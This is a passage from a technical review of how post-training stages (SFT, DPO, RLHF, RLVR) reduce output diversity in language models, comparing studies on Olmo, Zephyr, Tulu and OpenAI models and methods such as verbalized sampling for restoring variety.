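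Choosing simulated people to match the actual respondents did not help, as their answers were still at a distance of 0.48 from the real results. The simulation's failures were not limited to questions where GPT-4o knew little about public opinion. Its errors were almost uncorrelated across questions with the errors in GPT-4o's descriptions of public opinion. Even on the 25 questions that GPT-4o described worst, the simulated people were further from the real results than its descriptions were (0.49 against 0.34).

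In a separate test with 50 repeated calls, 57% of the combinations of person and question produced the same answer every time. This consistency may be realistic, because a real person would often repeat an answer too. The error is in the population totals, where the differences between simulated people did not reproduce the differences between real people.

Raising the temperature can't fix such extreme cases. On some of the artificial distributions, the top two options differed in score by more than 14 nats. Restoring a 70/30 split from a gap of 14 requires a temperature of about 17, but the service allowed at most 2. Changing the prompt worked better. When Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the personal description from call to call, the distance from the survey results fell from 0.46 to 0.36.

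For public opinion and familiar lists, post-training seems to hide diversity more than erase it. The model still has usable information about the alternatives, but an ordinary request rarely produces them. Restoring a few pre-trained layers in instruction-tuned models increased variety without new data, which fits this interpretation. However, the description was still 0.22 away from the survey results, and verbalized sampling recovered only two-thirds of the Tulu base model's diversity. Long RLVR runs may do more lasting damage, since some strategies for solving math problems became harder to elicit even when explicitly requested.

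Preference data can't be the only cause of the gap between describing a distribution and sampling from it. Jang and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that, according to its published description, was trained with supervised fine-tuning but not RLHF. Its average distance from the distributions it was told to sample was 0.45, compared with 0.20 for its base version.

### A reward for one answer can't reward variety

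Suppose every rater agrees that a good assistant should tell different jokes on different days. The usual training data don't record this preference, because raters compare individual replies, and the reward model scores each one without regard to the assistant's other likely replies. The average reward is therefore highest when the assistant always tells the best-scoring joke. Only the KL penalty depends on the assistant's distribution of replies, and it penalizes distance from the reference model, which may itself be narrow.

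A reward that compares replies with each other would change the optimum. Suppose one joke scores 1 and nine others score 0.95, and a developer subtracts half the collision probability (the chance that two independent replies tell the same joke) from the expected reward. With no KL penalty, the best model would tell the top joke 14.5% of the time and each of the others 9.5%. Estimating the collision probability requires at least two replies to the same prompt. Jang and colleagues recommend rewards scored over groups of samples for this reason, though they did not train a model with one.

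For many questions, people want a single consistent reply. If a model assigns a claim an 80% chance of being true, its reply should be "probably" every time, not "yes" four times out of five. Scoring individual replies works well here because one reply can express the uncertainty.

Random numbers are different because nobody can tell from a single number whether the model chose it fairly. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post by a researcher writing as Janus, reports that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97 when asked for a random integer between 0 and 100. An older base model, davinci, spread its choices widely, with a slight preference for 42. Typicality bias doesn't easily explain the change from 42 to 97, because raising probabilities to a power, as that bias would, never changes which answer is most likely. The comparison is loose, though, because text-davinci-002 may have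 come from a different base model.

Janus first attributed the mode collapse in text-davinci-002 to RLHF, then added a correction after learning that the model had not been trained with it. OpenAI said it trained the deployed models on the same human feedback data as its RLHF models, using a "similar but slightly different" method. The case suggests that models trained on human feedback can narrow severely without RLHF, but it doesn't show how much of the narrowing came from the feedback and how much from the undisclosed method.

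### What unlimited preference data would change

Some of the narrowing comes from errors in estimating people's preferences, which more comparisons would reduce. Suppose the population is evenly split between two replies and a developer asks ten people. Three times out of four, the result is 6 to 4 or more lopsided, and at β = 0.1 a model that fits that result exactly gives one reply at least 98% of the probability. With 10,000 comparisons, a typical sampling error would shift the model's probabilities only to about 55/45. Real reward models generalize across many pairs, so their errors are unlikely to be as large as in the ten-person example.

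Majority amplification would remain even with unlimited data. If 60% of people prefer y, the optimum at β = 0.1 would still give y 98.3% of the time. Typicality bias would also remain, because more ratings from people with the same bias would only make the estimate of that bias more precise.

Majority amplification and typicality bias each require both a difference in reward and a weak penalty, so neither is purely a fault of the data or of the algorithm. The inability to reward variety, however, is a fault of the objective, and collecting more ratings of single replies would not fix it.

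Developers might reduce the narrowing by changing how they select or score preference data, but not by collecting more of the same data. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of training data methods, describes DivPO, which keeps rare but high-quality replies when choosing preference data, and CRPO, which rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. Developers could also ask people to compare sets of five stories instead of single stories. A reward model trained on those choices could learn how much variety people want, but the language model would benefit only if its training also scored replies in sets.

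## At which stage of training do models lose diversity?

In open models with a checkpoint released after each stage, supervised fine-tuning usually reduces diversity the most. DPO often reduces it further, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards changes the average only slightly. Researchers still disagree about which stage is responsible, partly because they measure diversity in different ways. A loss that appears at one stage can also originate elsewhere, as when a model is trained on replies from another model that had already collapsed.

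### How RLHF got the blame

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, Janus's 2022 post about OpenAI's text-davinci-002, led many people to associate mode collapse with RLHF. When Janus asked the model "are bugs real?" several times at temperature 1, it kept replying that there was no one answer, often with a probability above 99% on the next token. When Janus rewrote parts of the reply and had the model continue, it usually adjusted to the new wording and then returned to almost the same final sentence. Raising the temperature to 1.4 changed little, and at 1.9 the replies turned into nonsense without becoming usefully varied.

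Janus later learned that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model, though RLHF had seemed a natural explanation for its lack of diversity. OpenAI had instead used a form of SFT, fine-tuning the model on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. Few if any of the rated outputs came from base models. RLHF could still be an indirect cause if it had made the models that wrote those outputs less diverse, because SFT could have passed that lack of diversity on to this model.

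OpenAI did use RLHF to train the next model, text-davinci-003. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a 2023 follow-up post, reports that this model did not share its predecessor's preference for the number 97. The base, fine-tuned and RLHF models had no consistent ranking by entropy across four prompts that asked for a random number. The post suggests that RLHF's KL penalty keeps entropy close to the starting model's, whereas ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty. However, when the penalty's coefficient β is small, the optimal policy can still collapse almost completely.

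Commenters disputed the finding. One objected that the entropy of a single token is weak evidence about the diversity of longer texts, and recalled an RLHF model whose stories all ended in a wedding party. This commenter also found text-davinci-003's poems far more uniform than text-davinci-002's. Another pointed out that the post had used the wrong base model for comparison, which was then corrected. A handful of random-number prompts and one reader's impressions of poems are not enough to establish whether text-davinci-002 or text-davinci-003 was less diverse.

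*Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) used a larger sample of 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models. Successive versions of GPT-3 became worse at writing from different authors' perspectives. OpenAI changed several things between versions, so this trend doesn't show which kind of training was responsible.

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (ICLR 2024), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues trained SFT and RLHF versions of the same models and compared them on summarization and instruction following, with 16 outputs per prompt. The RLHF versions handled unfamiliar inputs better, but their outputs were less varied. This is direct evidence that RLHF itself reduces diversity. The comparison doesn't show how much diversity SFT had removed, because it starts from models that had already gone through SFT.

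*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony et al., 2024) measured the effect of each training stage in a controlled series of models. It measured the diversity of next-token predictions and of whole outputs separately, and found that SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently. Karouzos and colleagues cite the study as evidence that reward-based training causes collapse in creative tasks. The distinction between token diversity and whole-output diversity also explains some of the later disagreements.

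### Three training paths from one base model

The most detailed comparison so far is the one by Karouzos and colleagues, who in April 2026 tested 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Its developers had trained the same base model along three paths:

- Think, which writes out its reasoning before answering, went through SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning examples from two teacher models, then DPO and RLVR.
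- Instruct, which answers directly, went through the same three stages, but with about 2.2 million SFT examples from a wider range of sources.
- RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. It has six versions, which differ in the kind of task rewarded or the length of training.

Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 outputs for each prompt in 15 tasks, including summarization, mathematics, programming, stories and contested questions of value. They used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, and removed the reasoning before comparing answers. The table shows how much the average embedding distance between answers changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

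| Path | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct ended with similar levels of diversity but lost it at different stages. The table shows a loss of 38 points for Instruct's SFT, measured from the base model, but this SFT started from the Think model after its own SFT. That model had kept only 38% of the base model's diversity, and further SFT on the broader data raised this to 62%, a gain of 24 points. Both rounds of SFT minimized cross-entropy, but the first greatly reduced diversity and the second partly restored it.

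DPO then removed 23 of Instruct's remaining 62 points (37%), but only 4 of Think's 38 (11%). Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO changes a collapsed model only slightly because the chosen and rejected responses both resemble what the model already writes. On three mathematics and programming tasks, DPO even made Think's responses slightly more varied.

The effect of reinforcement learning varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On GSM8K, Instruct lost 37% of the base model's diversity at this stage, more than at any other stage except SFT. On most tasks, Think became slightly more varied, mainly in programming and summarization. Karouzos and colleagues point out that this stage had no KL penalty, which could have let Think return to answers that SFT had suppressed.

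RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's diversity, but this doesn't rule out reinforcement learning as a cause of diversity loss, because these models also improved less. They solved between 50 and 61% of GSM8K problems on one attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. Training that barely changes a model's accuracy probably leaves most of its diversity intact. When Cui and colleagues improved base models' performance with reinforcement learning, entropy fell to nearly zero. The type of reward also mattered. RL-Zero kept 99% of the base model's diversity when trained to follow instructions and 88% when trained to write programs that pass tests.

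The Think and Instruct models lost variety mainly in meaning. On story prompts, a measure of variety in Think's wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average embedding distance between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A judge model rated Think's and Instruct's stories better than the base model's in over 97% of comparisons. RL-Zero's stories kept nearly all of the base model's variety but were rated better only about half the time. Think lost the most variety on contested questions of value (78%) and on TruthfulQA (79%), a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

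### Is the reasoning format responsible?

Think differs from Instruct in format as well as training data, because it writes out its reasoning before answering. That reasoning might lead it to the same answer every time, even if its weights still allowed others. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by giving Think an empty reasoning section, so that it had to answer immediately.

When the model answered with an empty reasoning section, its answers became hardly any more varied after any of the three training stages. Stories changed the most, gaining 0.046 in average distance, but they had lost 0.34. Accuracy changed much more, falling by 18% on GSM8K and by 32% on geometry problems. Since removing the reasoning format didn't restore diversity, the narrowing is probably in the weights. The test is not conclusive, because the model had never learned to answer with an empty reasoning section.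 It also measures only the variety of final answers, not of the reasoning behind them.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer right answers?

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether training reduced diversity only by removing mistakes. On six tasks with checkable answers, they measured diversity among all outputs and among only the correct ones. If training had only removed mistakes, the correct answers would have stayed as varied as before.

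The share of the drop in diversity that remained among correct answers depended on the task. It was 83% for following instructions with checkable requirements, 57 to 64% for mathematics, 38% on one programming benchmark and less than 10% on another. So the variety lost in instruction following was mostly among acceptable answers, while on the second programming benchmark it was nearly all among incorrect ones.

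When a model's correct answers become less varied, it also gains less from majority voting, a common way to improve accuracy by asking the same question many times and taking the most frequent answer. On algebra problems, RL-Zero's mathematics version and Think without its reasoning were each right about 49% of the time, but RL-Zero's correct answers were twice as varied. Voting over 16 attempts raised RL-Zero's accuracy by 15% and Think's by 7%.

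*Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, another study by Dang and colleagues, found that models became less likely during SFT to solve a problem at least once in many attempts, and that neither reinforcement learning nor self-improvement reversed this decline.

### Other pipelines

In *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (June 2026) compared the four released stages of OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter model. To measure diversity, they gave a separate base model several responses to the same prompt in sequence and calculated how surprising the last one was given the earlier ones. If the responses are repetitive, the last one is easy to predict. They multiplied this surprise by a measure of how plausible the responses were individually, so that random text would not count as diverse.

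Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, studied two further pipelines and concluded that SFT preserves diversity while DPO destroys it. Zephyr applies SFT and DPO to the Mistral 7B base model, and Tulu 3 applies SFT, DPO and RLVR to Llama 3.1 8B. Liu sampled ten answers to each of 200 TruthfulQA questions and clustered answers that shared enough two-letter sequences.

The table converts both sets of results into changes relative to the base model's diversity.

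| Pipeline and prompts | Measure | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, user requests | Remaining surprise | −32% | −9% | −1% |
| OLMo 2, prompts from NoveltyBench | Remaining surprise | −23% | −12% | −2% |
| Zephyr, TruthfulQA | Number of clusters | −7% | −7% | not used |
| Tulu 3, TruthfulQA | Number of clusters | −5% | +3% with RL | included with DPO |

OLMo 2 lost diversity at every stage, and SFT accounted for 63 to 76% of the total loss. Khoriaty and colleagues list a p-value of 1.0 for the drop at DPO on user requests, but describe the drop as significant in their text. It was large compared with the variation across 150 prompts, so the p-value is probably a misprint. More seriously, they gave the base model bare prompts and the other models a chat template. The template alone can make replies less varied, so some of the drop at SFT may come from the change of format.

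### The case against DPO

SFT also reduced diversity as measured by the number of clusters. In the Zephyr models, SFT and DPO lowered the number by almost equal amounts, and in Tulu 3, only SFT lowered it. Liu attributes the loss of diversity to DPO because of a different statistic, the share of questions on which all ten answers fell into one cluster. In the Zephyr models, this share rose from 0 to 1.5% after SFT and to 4.0% after DPO, which is three and then eight of the 200 questions.

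This statistic also tends to overstate the effect of whichever stage comes last. Suppose a model gives its favorite answer half the time, SFT raises this to 70%, and DPO raises it to 90%. The chance that ten answers are all the favorite rises from 0.1% to 2.8% and then to 35%. DPO appears to have caused nearly all the loss of diversity, even though each stage added 20 points to the favorite answer.

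Liu has better evidence from the entropy of next-token predictions, which fell in the Zephyr models from 1.175 to 1.055 nats at SFT and then to 0.776 at DPO. The drop at DPO was more than twice as large. Karouzos and colleagues also cite Peeperkorn and colleagues, who found the steepest drop in diversity at DPO in narrative writing. DPO can therefore reduce diversity more than SFT in some pipelines or by some measures.

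Liu's most striking figure comes from a different model, Qwen3-14B, which gave a single cluster of answers to 40% of the full set of 790 TruthfulQA questions. Its developers have not released a checkpoint between SFT and preference tuning, so outsiders can't tell which stage was responsible. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) nevertheless mentions this figure alongside Liu's conclusion that DPO, not SFT, lowers diversity.

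Another result that Liu cites as evidence of a DPO effect suggests that SFT has a larger one. In the verbalized-sampling experiments, the diversity score of a 70-billion-parameter Tulu model's poems fell from 20.8 to 10.8 at DPO. The final model kept 24% of its base model's diversity, so the base model must have scored about 45. The score therefore fell by about 24 points before DPO and by 10 points during it.

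### A study that found no worsening

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, argues that alignment training does not cause the recognizable style of AI writing. For 17 models, Mahapatra divided the frequency of each of 24 stylistic features, such as headings, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", in the model's outputs by its frequency in human-written text. Four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models showed no statistically significant difference, which Mahapatra takes as evidence that RLHF does not make the problem worse.

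The failure to detect a difference doesn't support that conclusion, because the results are too uncertain. The average ratio rose by 138%, 174% and 1,194% in three of the pairs and fell by 14% in the fourth. A few features with enormous ratios dominate these averages, so even a thirteenfold increase is hard to distinguish from chance.

The study compares how often models and people use certain features, which does not measure output diversity. A model that puts headings in every answer will have a very high ratio for headings, even if the content of its answers varies. A model could also use every feature as often as people do and still tell the same story each time. Mahapatra found that base models already overuse some features, which suggests that part of the AI style comes before post-training. But for models with undisclosed training data, the human baseline came from a public collection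 of text, so some of the gap may only reflect differences between that text and the training data.

### Why the results differ

The choice of measure probably explains much of the disagreement about SFT. Karouzos and colleagues found that post-training made wording more varied but meaning less varied. Liu's clusters depend on shared letters, so a model that rewords the same answer can appear diverse. For Qwen3-14B, the share of questions whose answers formed a single cluster rose from 40% to 79% when Liu used embeddings instead of letters. Liu did not use embeddings to compare the training stages, so diversity of meaning could have fallen more during SFT in Zephyr and Tulu 3 than the small measured losses suggest.

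Sampling temperature can also change how much of the diversity loss seems to come from each stage. In a hypothetical example, a base model gives three answers 50, 30 and 20% of the time. SFT changes these shares to 60, 25 and 15%, and DPO then changes them to 80, 12 and 8%. If diversity is measured as the chance that two answers differ, SFT accounts for 23% of the total loss at temperature 1 and 34% at temperature 0.6. Karouzos and colleagues sampled at 0.6, while Liu and Khoriaty and colleagues used temperature 1 for their comparisons of stages. The lower temperature may have made SFT look somewhat worse in Olmo 3, but it can't explain why SFT was also the most damaging stage in OLMo 2.

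Answer length also affects measured diversity. Liu limited most answers to 40 tokens. In a test with 50 questions, when Qwen3-14B could write up to 200 tokens, the share of questions whose answers formed a single cluster fell from 32% to 8%. Longer answers have more room for differences in wording, so they score as more diverse on a measure based on letters even if their main point is the same.

How much diversity reinforcement learning removes depends on whether DPO counts as part of it. Not counting DPO, reinforcement learning added 4 points to Think's diversity and removed 5 from Instruct's and 1 to 2 from OLMo 2's. Counting DPO, the net change was zero for Think, a loss of 28 points for Instruct and a loss of 10 to 14 for OLMo 2. SFT removed more in every case, though the SFT figure for Instruct includes the earlier training on Think's data. None of these pipelines used RLHF with a learned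 reward model as a separate final stage, so these results don't contradict Kirk and colleagues' finding that RLHF reduces diversity further.

### Where a loss occurs and what causes it

Measuring losses as a percentage of the base model's diversity makes later stages look less harmful. If two stages each remove half of the remaining diversity, the first removes 50 percentage points and the second only 25. A stage that follows a severe collapse may appear harmless because little diversity is left. DPO had little effect on Think's diversity, but it might have reduced it considerably if SFT had not done so first.

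SFT can also pass on the effects of reinforcement learning. Think's training examples came from two teacher models, one of which was DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning. If that training narrowed the teacher's answers, Think would have learned the narrower answers through cross-entropy, and the loss of diversity would appear at SFT. The same uncertainty applies to text-davinci-002. Finding the original cause would require measuring the diversity of the teachers and of the models they started from.

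Each stage also combines a method with a dataset, a starting point and a set of training choices. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the data determines where diversity collapses. Their evidence fits that conclusion, but they compared existing models and did not vary the data themselves. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) varied the data in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* by fine-tuning models on synthetic text from different numbers of sources. Diverse sources helped preserve the variety of the models' outputs, as the narrow-data explanation predicts.

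In October 2026, Dierking and colleagues kept the goal of training fixed and changed the method. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions in which each answer reflects one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. They trained models to favor one side, using SFT on three models, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

All three methods made the chosen side dominate the models' answers, including on topics that were absent from training. With SFT, models took that side on nearly all new questions after a small fraction of the first pass through the data. A one-sided training signal is therefore enough to cause collapse with any of the three methods. The experiment can't show which method is worst, because the amounts of training aren't comparable across methods. It also doesn't show what would happen if the training answers varied. SFT could in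 principle match that variety, but a reward might still narrow it.

None of these comparisons measures the diversity of human responses. Three quarters of OLMo 2's loss of diversity on user requests happened during SFT, but without a human baseline it is unclear how much of that was mode collapse and how much corrected a base model that was too random.

### Can better prompting undo the loss?

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made after training can't solve the problem on their own. But in their main experiments they tried only one such change, suppressing Think's reasoning, and it didn't help. Mozo Quesada and colleagues also compared four families of models with and without reasoning, and found that reasoning made no difference to the variety of character names in stories.

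Changing a model's sampling settings does not help much either. In Liu's tests, top-p sampling made Qwen3-14B's answers slightly more alike. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.5 lowered the share of questions whose answers all fell into one cluster from 62% to 38%, which still left a lot of repetition.

Changing the request can do considerably more, as verbalized sampling showed. In a study of 44,782 stories by 20 models, Mozo Quesada and colleagues combined that method with a record of names already used. The model first writes a story with placeholders for the characters, then proposes five sets of names with a probability for each. A program chooses a set, favoring names that have been rare so far, and adds the chosen names to its record.

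Two characters drawn at random from a model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time on average without this method, and 0.4% of the time with its strictest version. These collision probabilities cover stories written for many different prompts, so they don't measure the diversity of answers to one fixed prompt. Most of the improvement came from writing the story first and then asking for several sets of names, which cut the rate by 89% even without the record. The full method used 3.3 times as many tokens as an ordinary request.

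Forbidding the 20 most common names worked less well, because models started overusing other names. Under the ban, Llama 3.3 70B used the name "Zorvath" 78 times in about 200 stories, and its collision probability rose from 2.8% to 8.1%. The more successful method makes names more varied but not plots, which stay similar when the prompt includes no picture or text to build on. It also isn't designed to match the rate at which human writers reuse names, so lowering the collision probability could eventually lead to over-dispersion, with names repeating less often than in human writing.

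These gains contradict a broad reading of the claim by Karouzos and colleagues. But they depend on the user knowing what kind of variety to ask for and the model being able to respond. In experiments by Dierking and colleagues, models became less able to take the opposing side as one-sided training continued, even when explicitly told to. Most of these failures occurred on questions where the model could no longer tell which answer matched the requested view. Further fine-tuning only on recognizing the matching answer restored much of the lost ability, while the model's usual answers stayed mostly one-sided.
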